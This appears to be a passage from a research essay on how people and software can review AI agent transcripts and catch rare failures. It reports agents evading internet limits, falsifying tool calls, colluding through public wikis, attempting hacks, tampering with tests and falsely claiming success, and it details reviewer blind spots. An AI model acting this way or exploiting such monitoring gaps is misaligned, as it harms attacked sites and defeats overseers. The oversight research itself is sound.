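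The records had other weaknesses, because agents had communicated through other channels and had deliberately falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out more serious tampering.

The transcripts were also long, often many millions of tokens each. A token is a word or part of a word, so two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, or about 100 hours of reading. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't make such a transcript quick to review. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets.

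### Traces on public websites

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's transcripts, but agents that reach the internet leave traces on other people's websites. In early September 2026, researchers reported that thousands of agents, since linked to OpenAI, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a test. A moderator had cleaned up the agents' posts as spam on June 2, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). That was a reasonable judgment for someone who had never heard of agents doing this. After the report described the pattern, volunteers found more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

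Researchers at Transluce and elsewhere then searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on request and can publish the result. Agents had been using it to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The evidence of agent activity is fairly strong from March 6, 2026, about two months before the earliest activity previously reported, and weaker for November 2025. The researchers also compared targets, methods and timing, and linked part of the activity to agents that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own.

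They also found attempts to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were looking up data for tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and tried hacking when ordinary requests failed. A search limited to cybersecurity tests, like Anthropic's in July, would miss such failures.

None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, but the public records leave out private scans and anything the agents did by other routes, so they may not show how serious the failure was. On the day the researchers published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, probably in an overlapping incident.

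A week after the first report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education website and Library and Archives Canada. The same team found these attempts by combining the urlquery.net data it had already published with records from a Portuguese web archive.

Public traces can also be hard to attribute. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case found in October in which agents may have been searching historical newspapers through urlquery.net. The model and its operator are both unknown.

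### What was lacking in each case

| Case | What was lacking |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | Coverage: routine review included only a sample of test transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Coverage: the July search left out its transcripts |
| Notes to "the reviewer" | Apparently nothing: Anthropic noticed them and acted |
| Calculator hacking | Coverage before release, because OpenAI ran the audit only in retrospect; how anyone found it afterwards is unclear |
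| OpenAI's message board, May to early July | A reviewer who saw the significance |
| OpenAI's message board, from July 8 | Coverage: the reasoning monitors didn't run on these tests |
| Agents' posts on the German wiki | A reviewer who saw the significance |
| Agent activity on urlquery.net | Records: outside researchers had only partial public traces |

Ranking isn't the main problem in any of these cases, which is a reason to fix coverage first. But these cases don't show that companies rank their transcripts well, because known failures are a biased sample, like the payments that fraud investigators check. If a monitor covered a transcript with a serious failure but ranked it too low for anyone to open, the failure is probably still undiscovered and can't appear in the table.

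Better ranking could also improve coverage indirectly. Companies review samples partly because they don't have the resources to examine everything closely, and an anomaly score that takes little compute could cover every test run. Its ranking of Anthropic's intrusions would have depended on the features. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets, so a count of outside addresses would probably have made its run stand out, but anyone who thought of counting them could have written a rule instead. With a general-purpose embedding, an attack on a real company might look much like the attacks on practice targets that the exercises require.

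A feedback loop could also have compounded some reviewers' mistakes, such as the dismissal of correct warnings about flawed training environments at Anthropic. On the German wiki, agents were active until June 22, so a loop trained on the moderator's June 2 verdict would have ranked their new posts lower for almost three weeks.

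## Experiments on what reviewers overlook

The moderator who deleted the agents' posts from the German wiki had the evidence on screen and took it for spam. Feedback loops treat verdicts like that one as correct, so it matters how often reviewers make mistakes and what kind they make. Suppose an agent disables a test in order to pass it. A reviewer might give the transcript a low interest label because of any of four errors:

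- They read past the step and don't see it.
- They see the step but judge it to be normal debugging.
- They recognize the failure but prefer something more dramatic, such as a break-in from yesterday's batch.
- They have seen 30 disabled tests this week and are tired of them, although this agent also did something new.

The software receives the same low number each time. Psychologists have studied the first two errors far more than the others, mostly with images instead of text.

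### Gorillas in lung scans

People often miss something fully visible when they don't expect it and are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count how often basketball players in white shirts pass a ball, and about half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 participants without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. A record of which parts of a transcript a reviewer scrolled through would therefore be poor evidence of what they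 noticed.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and others like it. Some of the later experiments used larger samples or more realistic problems.

| People tested | Task | Unexpected item | Noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 radiologists | Find lung nodules | Gorilla in a lung scan | 4 (17%) |
| 699 anesthesiologists and residents | Answer questions about surgery cases | Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 34 (5%) |
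| 50 radiologists | Find lung nodules | Large breast mass | 17 (34%) |
| The same 50 radiologists | Find lung nodules | Swollen lymph nodes | 35 (70%) |
| 142 people with varying resuscitation training | Watch a video of a simulated cardiac arrest | Disconnected oxygen supply | 34 (24%) |

The breast mass and the lymph nodes are more informative than the gorillas, because a radiologist might encounter them in practice and would want to report them. Hults and colleagues doubt that these findings test inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because radiologists know that scans sometimes show unrelated problems and may have been paying some attention to that possibility. Missing them is just as bad for the patient whether or not it counts as inattentional blindness.

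Reviewers overlook much less when they are told what to look for. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients, on average. But nobody can tell a reviewer what a novel failure looks like in advance. The closest substitute is to ask for anything strange, and none of these experiments measured how much that helps.

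Experience does not reliably stop people from overlooking things. In another of the reviewed studies, 83% of medical students noticed a patient's unexpected head movement in a video of an operation, compared with 42% of anesthesiologists. The anesthesiologists may have been concentrating on the signs that usually matter. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla among the players, although its subtitle says that expertise can increase such blindness.

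Tests of memory and attention also barely predict who will notice an unexpected object, so a company probably can't solve the problem by hiring reviewers with better memory or attention. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second review by people with different expectations or goals.

### A misplaced sentence

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with text. They gave 90 physicians three minutes with each of four written radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an extra sentence in a passage about the patient's bones. For 46 of the physicians, the sentence stated that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning people not to blink.

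Thirty-three of the 44 physicians (75%) pointed out the television quote, but only 10 of the 46 (22%) pointed out the sentence about pupils. A body scan can't show how pupils react, so that sentence was just as out of place, but it sounded like the rest of the report. An agent's false statement that it had run all the tests would also sound like the rest of its transcript.

The 22% may be too low, because the form didn't ask about misplaced sentences. A physician could have noticed the eye result, taken it for a clerical error and written nothing. The experiment therefore can't distinguish failing to notice something from noticing it and judging it normal.

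This is closer to reading transcripts than any experiment with images, but important differences remain. A reviewer can search a transcript and reread it, which should help. But a transcript may be thousands of times longer than a radiology report, and the evidence may be in two distant places, such as a claim in the final message and a command missing from the middle. The experiments show that competent people regularly overlook things in plain view, in text as well as in images, but their percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for transcripts.

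### Rare targets

Serious agent failures are also harder to catch because they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those from airport baggage scanners. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers' explanation was that people who keep answering "nothing there" gradually spend less time on each search.

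Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), reproduced this result and found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their answers. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
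|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent." They took less than three seconds per display on average, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to someone who spends ten minutes on a transcript. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained radiologists' errors for the same reason, since radiologists typically take 30 to 90 seconds per X-ray.

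Later evidence from a hospital suggests that it does explain some of them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the scans in that session showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. The sessions differed in other ways, since no patient's treatment depended on the second, but the result shows that the effect isn't limited to rapid key presses.

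Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. People may become worse at telling targets from other things, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. The theory measures these with

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where H is the share of targets that people report and F is the share of empty displays in which they wrongly report one. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to say that a target is present.

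For Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, the hit rate H fell from 90% to 69% as tools became rare, and the false-alarm rate F fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. These averages give a d′ of 3.74 when tools were common and 3.73 when they were rare, so discrimination hardly changed, but the criterion c rose from 0.59 to 1.37.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no significant effect on how well they could tell targets from non-targets. The shift in reluctance was larger in smaller studies, so the average may exaggerate it.

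The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Transcript reviewers seldom learn this, so they may be affected less. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead widen a category as its members become rarer. A reviewer who sees fewer serious failures over time could therefore start marking minor ones as interesting. We can't tell from these experiments whether transcript reviewers would narrow or widen what they count as interesting.

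*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players looking for 78 illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A good ranking should reduce this problem for familiar failures by making them common among the logs that people read. It may not help with a novel failure, which would still be rare among those logs.

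Broadly defined targets are also harder to find. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for any member of certain categories. When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific objects. "Anything strange" is a broader target than any category in that experiment.

Researchers have had little success reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only attempt that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

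### Looking with a question in mind

The question a reviewer is trying to answer can determine which evidence they notice. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. When plotted against each other, the two measures formed a picture of a waving gorilla. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average steps, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

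Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses (64%) found the gorilla, compared with five of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). The first group was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher describe that group as almost five times more likely to find it, but their figure is an odds ratio.

The sample was small, so the evidence is weak. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* calculated that the results are about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if they have no effect. Someone who started out undecided between these two possibilities should then be about 86% confident that hypotheses make people miss it. The ratio falls to three if the analysis also allows that hypotheses might help people notice it.

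In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that a gorilla has nothing to do with health data, so missing it isn't like missing a discovery. They argue that nobody can look at data without expectations, and that even statistical tools contain assumptions about what matters. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that the gorilla was only a way of checking whether students had plotted the data. They take a hypothesis to be an idea that someone sets out to test, and argue that people can explore data without one even though they always have background knowledge.

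The reply makes the experiment more relevant to transcripts. Unlike the radiologists, who overlooked a gorilla on their screens, students who never made the plot never had the gorilla in front of them. Similarly, a reviewer who asks a language model whether each agent tampered with a test may read only the answers, not the transcripts. Felin and colleagues' argument about tools also applies to anomaly scores, which depend on someone's choice of features.

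### Standards that change with reading

Reviewers can also change their minds about what deserves a flag. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for language model outputs. It suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each, and chooses the checks that best match the user's grades on a sample of outputs. Shankar found that people need criteria before they can grade, but that grading also changes their criteria, an effect the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

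This partly helps people looking for new kinds of failure. A reviewer may reject two runs in which agents read a project's version history, then realize on seeing a third that the agents were copying the answers. But if the software uses the labels to choose which runs to show next, the first two rejections may keep the reviewer from ever seeing the third. The early labels also remain in the training data, so unless someone revises them, the software learns from a mix of two standards.

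Agreeing on a standard for reviewing agent transcripts takes a lot of work. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 transcripts of agents doing scientific research, averaging 92 steps each. Experts first read complete runs without a checklist and recorded whatever failures they saw. They grouped these into categories, and had 45 by the time further reading produced no new ones.

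Three experts then independently labeled a sample of 50 transcripts. After each round of labeling, they added, merged or clarified categories. In the fifth round, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on failures that required judgment about the agent's reasoning than on those that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the report.

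Careful discussion can therefore make reviewers fairly consistent, at least when they have time for five rounds. But three reviewers who agree may all have overlooked the same step. The study also gives a reason to let reviewers see more than the transcript. A language model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures the experts had labeled, while an agent that could also inspect the code, data and logs found 80.7%. The agent also had more detailed instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

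### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

Direct evidence of reviewers' mistakes comes from Anthropic, which trains its models in environments that each combine a task with software that scores the result. A flawed environment may reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could remove or fix them.

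Anthropic reported in August that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives when the environments were in fact flawed. These environments then stayed in training longer than they should have. This is a clear case of reviewers looking at a problem and judging it normal. A monitor had already flagged the environments, so a better ranking wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

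Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, what share of dismissals were wrong, or why reviewers made these mistakes. Their workload may have been too heavy, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that reviewers came to expect them. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise. In signal detection terms, stricter criteria for dismissal lower c, so reviewers should miss fewer flaws but accept more false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, reviewers would need better evidence or more time with each flag.

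Such mistakes can have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which monitors or quality reviewers had found opportunities to cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The company's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree. It isn't known whether any of the 80 were among those wrongly dismissed.

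### How one wrong label spreads

A Gaussian process like the one in Protege shows how far a mistaken label reaches beyond the transcript that the reviewer opened. Suppose that interest runs from 0 to 1, that every transcript starts with a predicted interest of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and that labels have a noise variance of 0.1. A reviewer opens the first known example of a new failure and gives it a 0. For another transcript whose similarity to it is r, the prediction and variance become

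μ = 0.5 − 0.5r/1.1 and σ² = 1 − r²/1.1

A common way to explore is to rank items by μ + σ, the prediction plus one standard deviation, which favors items the model is unsure about.

| Similarity to the mislabeled transcript | Predicted interest | Variance | Score with exploration (μ + σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The predicted interest of a transcript very similar to the mislabeled one drops from 0.5 to 0.09. Its variance also falls, because the model now has evidence about that region, so it becomes a lower priority for exploration too. The less similar transcript drops only to 0.36, but this may be enough to hide it. If a million other transcripts are still at 0.5, it ranks below all of them.

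One correct label could undo much of the damage. If a reviewer gave a 1 to a second example of the failure, the prediction for a third example equally similar to both would return to 0.5. But somebody would have to open the second example first. The Microsoft analyst's deliberately false labels did cause this kind of damage, pushing a whole family of real attacks down the list.

This makes a single miss more serious than it would be in ordinary reading. Suppose a collection contains five examples of a new failure, and a reader has a 22% chance of recognizing each one, the rate for the misplaced sentence about pupils. If five people each read one example independently, the chance that at least one of them recognizes the failure is 71%. If the first reader's miss keeps the other four examples from being read, the chance stays at 22%.

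A reviewer's preference for dramatic failures can keep a quieter one from being found, even if every label is honest. If the reviewer gives a break-in a 1, the scores of transcripts with a similarity of 0.9 to it rise to 0.91, while a quiet failure unlike anything labeled so far stays at 0.5. If the reviewer can read 50 transcripts a week, 50 that resemble the break-in are enough to keep the quiet failure off the list, unless the selection rule favors transcripts with uncertain scores. None of the experiments above measured this preference, but the search in which merging galaxies got top marks shows how it can affect which items reach the top of a list. Something similar can happen within a single transcript. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice another in the same image, so a reviewer who finds a break-in at step 40 might pay less attention to step 400.

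A tired reviewer's attention may drift, and even a fully alert reviewer may get bored with a type of failure and stop rewarding it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

Suppose a reviewer labels six transcripts in which an agent disabled a test, giving the first three a 1 and the next three a 0, and all such transcripts have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The prediction for a seventh is back at 0.5, the same as for a transcript unlike anything the reviewer has seen. But its variance is only 0.13, which counts as well understood, so exploration skips it even if the agent also did something new.

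## A worked design for agent transcripts

A feedback loop for agent transcripts would need protection against these mistakes. No published study appears to have run the full loop on agent transcripts with people's interest labels, so the design below is a proposal. Researchers have tested a few of its parts on agent logs, but most of the evidence comes from other fields, and nobody has tested the parts together.

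Several tools come close to this design. Hodoscope ranks agent actions but doesn't learn from the reviewer. Docent uses reviewers' labels to improve a model judge's instructions. Transluce explains that when a person disagrees with the judge, Docent's refinement agent uses those cases to propose better instructions. This helps the judge detect a behavior that somebody has already described, but it doesn't change which transcripts people read next. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling transcripts at random or by rules that a person sets in advance, such as picking successful runs with suspiciously few steps.

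### What 50 reviews a week can find

Suppose that agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, people can review 50, and 20 of the transcripts contain the same novel failure. If people read b transcripts at random from a group of M that contains k failures, the chance of opening at least one failure is approximately

1 − (1 − b/M)^k

The table applies this to different rankings, assuming that the failure is equally common every week.

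| Where the failures are | Chance of opening one in a week | Time to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anywhere in the 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 13 years |
| 10 in the top 10,000 | 5% | 14 weeks |
| 10 in the top 5,000 | 10% | 7 weeks |
| 10 in the top 750 | 50% | 1 week |

An anomaly score that puts half the failures in the top 1% would already be much better than reading at random. Feedback would then have to move those ten failures from the top 10,000 into the top 750, a factor of 13, to reach an even chance within a week. In the US defense exercise, feedback shortened the list by a factor of 2 to 16. A factor of 13 is possible but optimistic, especially since the simulated analyst in that exercise never made a mistake.

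The table's figures are also correct only if reviewers recognize the failure whenever they open a transcript that contains it. If they recognize it half the time, the 50% in the last row falls to 29%.

Random audits can't make up for a poor ranking of rare failures. If people audit ten random transcripts a week for a year and find nothing, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

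1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.6%

That would still allow about 5,700 failures a week. To show that the rate is below 20 in a million, the team would need about 150,000 clean audits, which would take 288 years at ten a week. But the audits can reveal a common failure that the ranking misses. If one transcript in 200 contains it, a year of audits has a 93% chance of including at least one example.

A team could also use the audits to see whether new kinds of failure are still appearing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a statistical method for bounding the chance of unseen kinds as testing continues. One version counts a failure as unseen if its description isn't similar enough to that of any earlier failure. A person or model still has to detect each failure and describe it.

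### Actions, runs and features

The software could score single actions or whole runs. Hodoscope works with single actions, which makes repeated tricks easy to see but can miss damage that builds up over several ordinary steps. Auditors can similarly score a whole journal entry or each of its several lines. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, detectors scored the lines of a public test ledger, and each entry received the score of its most suspicious line.

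The same arrangement would work for agent transcripts. The software would score every action, give each run its highest action score, and open the run at that action. According to Dubois and colleagues, reading roughly five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more helpful than reading the entire transcript.

The software should rank each run against others of similar length, because otherwise the longest runs would fill the list. If one harmless action in 10,000 gets a very high score by chance, a run of 50 actions has a 0.5% chance of containing such an action, while a run of 5,000 has a 39% chance.

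Some failures are visible only if you compare two steps. The ledger in *Machine learning for journal entry testing* had 102,429 entries, including 20 payments that referred to an unrelated transaction. None of the nine detectors that worked without labels ranked more than one of the 20 in its top 1,000 entries, and a classifier trained on the correct labels found none. Comparing each payment with the transaction it referred to put all 20 in the top 1,000.

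Software could compare the claims in an agent's final message with the commands in its log and count the claims that have no matching command. This might reveal checks that the agent reported but never ran. An anomaly score would probably miss them because, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out, an omission barely changes the shape of a run.

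The way software encodes a feature also matters. In an experiment on four real company ledgers, the audit researchers planted postings to accounts that nobody had used before. On three of the ledgers, three detectors found all of these within the first 100 postings. The researchers also planted postings whose contra account (the account on the other side of the transaction) was new, and no detector found more than 15% of those. The encoding gave every account its own column but described most contra accounts only by how common they were. Similarly, a count of the web addresses that an agent contacted could hide an address that no agent had contacted before.

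The design therefore uses both embeddings of action summaries, as in Hodoscope, and plain measurements, such as the number of files changed and whether an outside address is new. At Hodoscope's default prices, summarizing a million transcripts of 50 actions each would cost about $150,000 a week. Summarizing only the 100,000 runs that looked oddest on the plain measurements would cut the cost to $15,000, but the team could miss failures that show up only in the summaries.

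The design also keeps incomplete runs, which Dubois and colleagues remove when preparing logs, because the agent itself may have cut them short.

### A starting score from several detectors

A single detector can rank many real anomalies at the top of its list, yet nearly all of them may be of one kind. On the largest company ledger in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, three detectors each averaged 98 anomalies in their first 100 postings, but at least 95.8 of those were postings to new accounts. On the public ledger, two simple detectors that look at each field separately found few anomalies near the top, but reached all eight types within 1,103 and 1,386 entries. The detector that found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 entries didn't reach the last type until entry 4,641.

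The simple detectors' breadth came with many false alarms. Nearly all of their first 100 entries were legitimate postings to rarely used accounts, such as wages and rent. A few rejections could clear many false alarms like these, so a broad starting list and a feedback loop may work well together.

For transcripts, the design uses three detectors:

- a comparison between groups, such as a new model and the previous one
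- an isolation forest on the plain measurements
- a comparison of each step with successful runs, similar to the detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*

The software takes the top unread run from each list in turn, as in Pelleg and Moore's interleaving, instead of averaging the scores. A failure that scores 0.99 on one list and 0.5 on the other two would average 0.66 and rank below every run that scored 0.7 on all three.

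Another option is to learn from labels how to combine detector scores. In *Supervised Score Aggregation for Active Anomaly Detection*, Bleakley and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on the scores of several detectors instead of on the raw data. In simulated and real trials, this usually did better than a weighted sum. It could suit a team with few labels, because a handful of scores is easier to learn from than an embedding with 3,072 numbers. But the classifier couldn't distinguish a broken log from a real attack with the same scores, so the software would still need the embeddings to recognize near copies of rejected artefacts.

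### Separate labels for new, harmful and artefact

Reviewers can give a low interest label for different reasons, so in this design they also answer whether the run is new to the team, whether the agent did something harmful, and whether the run looks odd only because of a logging or software fault. They can answer "unsure" to any of these questions, and they name the type of failure or artefact if they recognize it. *Annotrace* (2026), a workbench for labeling individual steps of agent runs, already lets users write and edit such questions.

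| Verdict | Effect on similar unread runs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar artefact or ordinary behavior | Move down for a limited time | None |
| Harmful and familiar | Leave the list if the monitor recognizes them | Add to the monitor's count |
| Harmful and new | No change | Second reader, then a search for more examples |
| New but apparently harmless | No change | Second reader if time allows |
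| Unsure | No change | Second reader or a specialist |

Under these rules, confirming a failure never raises the ranking of similar runs. A separate search collects those runs, so they can't crowd out everything else, as merging galaxies did in Etsebeth and colleagues' list. The defense exercise suggests that this needn't hurt performance much before the first discovery, because all the improvement there came from rejections. However, people might take longer to find a new failure that is distantly related to a known one.

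The third label also limits the damage from one kind of mistake. If a reviewer sees that a run is unusual but wrongly thinks it harmless, similar runs stay where they are. They still fall if the reviewer doesn't notice anything unusual and calls the run ordinary.

### Exploring by groups

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to search for mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. In one experiment, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures of black dogs and of cats in other colors confidently labeled white dogs as cats. Its confidence scores didn't reveal these mistakes, so the researchers searched for them as follows.

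1. Divide the items into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and give each group a short description.
2. Have a person check one random item from each group.
3. For every group i, add the average value of its checked items, u_i, to an allowance for uncertainty, b_i.
4. Check a random item from the group with the highest total, and return to step 3.

A mistake is worth 1 and a correct answer 0, minus a small charge for the person's time. The allowance is

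b_i = √(2 ln n / n_i)

where n_i is the number of checks in the group and n is the total number of checks. (The full version gives earlier checks less weight as a group runs out of items.) Suppose that people have made 100 checks. Group A has had ten, which revealed two mistakes, so its total is 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16 if we ignore the charge for time. Group B has had two checks and no mistakes, so its total is 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, and the next check goes to B.

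On the image data, this method did better than checking items at random, checking the least certain ones, or checking those least similar to the training data. It relies on mistakes forming clumps and on features that can tell those clumps apart. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without such features, no learning method would beat a blind search.

They could also check a far larger share of the items, 20%. Fifty reviews for a million transcripts would rarely be enough to show where a novel failure is. Suppose that the software divides the top 10,000 transcripts into 25 groups of 400, and that all ten failures fall in one group. Reading two transcripts from each group would have a 4.9% chance of finding a failure, the same as reading 50 at random. The software could favor the right group only after a reviewer found the first failure.

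Before then, the main benefit is that no group goes unread for long, even if reviewers have rejected everything they saw in it. This would limit the damage from mistaken rejections. A team could start with the following weekly budget.

| Reviews | Source |
|---|---|
| 25 | The top of the combined list, with no more than one from each group |
| 10 | The groups with the fewest recent reviews, including those that rejections have pushed down |
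| 10 | Random transcripts from the full million |
| 5 | Second readings |

The software would need at least 25 groups at the top of the list to select 25 different runs from there. If the ranking is good enough to place ten failures in the top 750, 25 random reviews of that region have a 29% chance of including at least one, compared with 50% if all 50 reviews came from there. Reaching an even chance would therefore take two weeks instead of one. The extra week is worth accepting for protection against a wrong ranking, although the exact split is a guess.

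### Second readings and labels that expire

Reading every transcript twice would be a poor use of time. Suppose each reviewer independently recognizes a novel failure half the time. If the team reads 50 of the top 750 transcripts once, it has a 29% chance of recognizing at least one of the ten failures. If it reads 25 of them twice, the chance is 22%, because a transcript that one reviewer has cleared is less likely to contain a failure than one nobody has read.

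This calculation leaves out the effect of a mistaken rejection on other runs. Wrongly rejecting a run with 8,000 near copies could hide all of them, while the same mistake on a run with three does little damage. The five repeat readings should therefore go first to the new failures and the unclear cases, then to the rejections that would push down the largest number of unread runs, which the software can count before it applies the label. The second reader shouldn't see the first verdict and should preferably have a different background from the first reader.

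Rejections should also expire, perhaps after 12 weeks, or as soon as a new model or scaffold replaces the old one. Reviewers can then reconsider similar runs if their standards or their understanding of past events have changed. For example, Anthropic first described its intrusions mainly as an operational failure and a month later identified two alignment problems.

The workload should be manageable. If reviewers know of 30 families of artefacts and check each again every 12 weeks, they will do an average of 2.5 reviews a week. Staggering the expiry dates would keep all 30 from returning to the list at once.

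### Moving a known failure to a monitor

Once two readers have confirmed a new kind of failure, the team writes a description for a supervised monitor and searches the old logs. Runs the monitor catches then leave the discovery list. Lakkaraju and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their method, further examples of a type could lose value once people have seen enough of them and told the engineers.

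The first description will often be too narrow. When Dubois and colleagues investigated why a model did badly on cybersecurity tasks, they noticed it sometimes refused to continue. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found models also refused in many other ways. Docent's refinement agent could help here, since Transluce designed it to improve instructions using labeled mistakes. The team should also test the new monitor on runs it has already labeled, because examples from Hodoscope made one strong monitor considerably worse.

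A description can also be too broad, like the category "incomplete", so it should include what the agent did and, if possible, why. If the team read one randomly chosen removed run each week, it would have some chance of noticing that the monitor is removing something new.

### Could a language model supply the labels?

Fifty labels a week are very few, and a language model could provide thousands. Luo, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *ALPHA*, tested this on system logs from a large data center, using GPT-4o to label entries as normal or anomalous. With several standard ways of writing the instructions, the model was right 71% to 75% of the time. The researchers then improved the instructions using a small hand-labeled set and added these steps:

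1. Divide the log entries into 15 clusters using their embeddings.
2. Have the model label the five entries closest to the center of each cluster.
3. Give the whole cluster the label that most of the five received.

In most tests, this mislabeled fewer than five entries, even when there were 5,000. Classifiers trained on the resulting labels did about as well as those trained on 5,000 human labels.

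This is a strong result, but for a much easier problem. Anomalies made up 60% of the training data and 20% to 40% of the test data, and were of kinds that people had already labeled. A kind of failure that appears in 20 of a million transcripts would be unlikely to form one of 15 clusters. Those 20 transcripts would probably lie far from the center of a large cluster of ordinary runs, and would receive the label "normal" without the model reading them.

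Voting can also make a judge less accurate on cases it usually gets wrong. The majority of five independent labels is right about 90% of the time if each label has a 75% chance of being right, but only about 10% of the time if each has a 25% chance, as might happen with a trick that looks routine.

The evidence on agent runs is less encouraging. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a study by Advani of agents that falsely reported success. Advani tested five model judges, each with five sets of instructions. No combination had more than a 65% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, compared with 50% for guessing.

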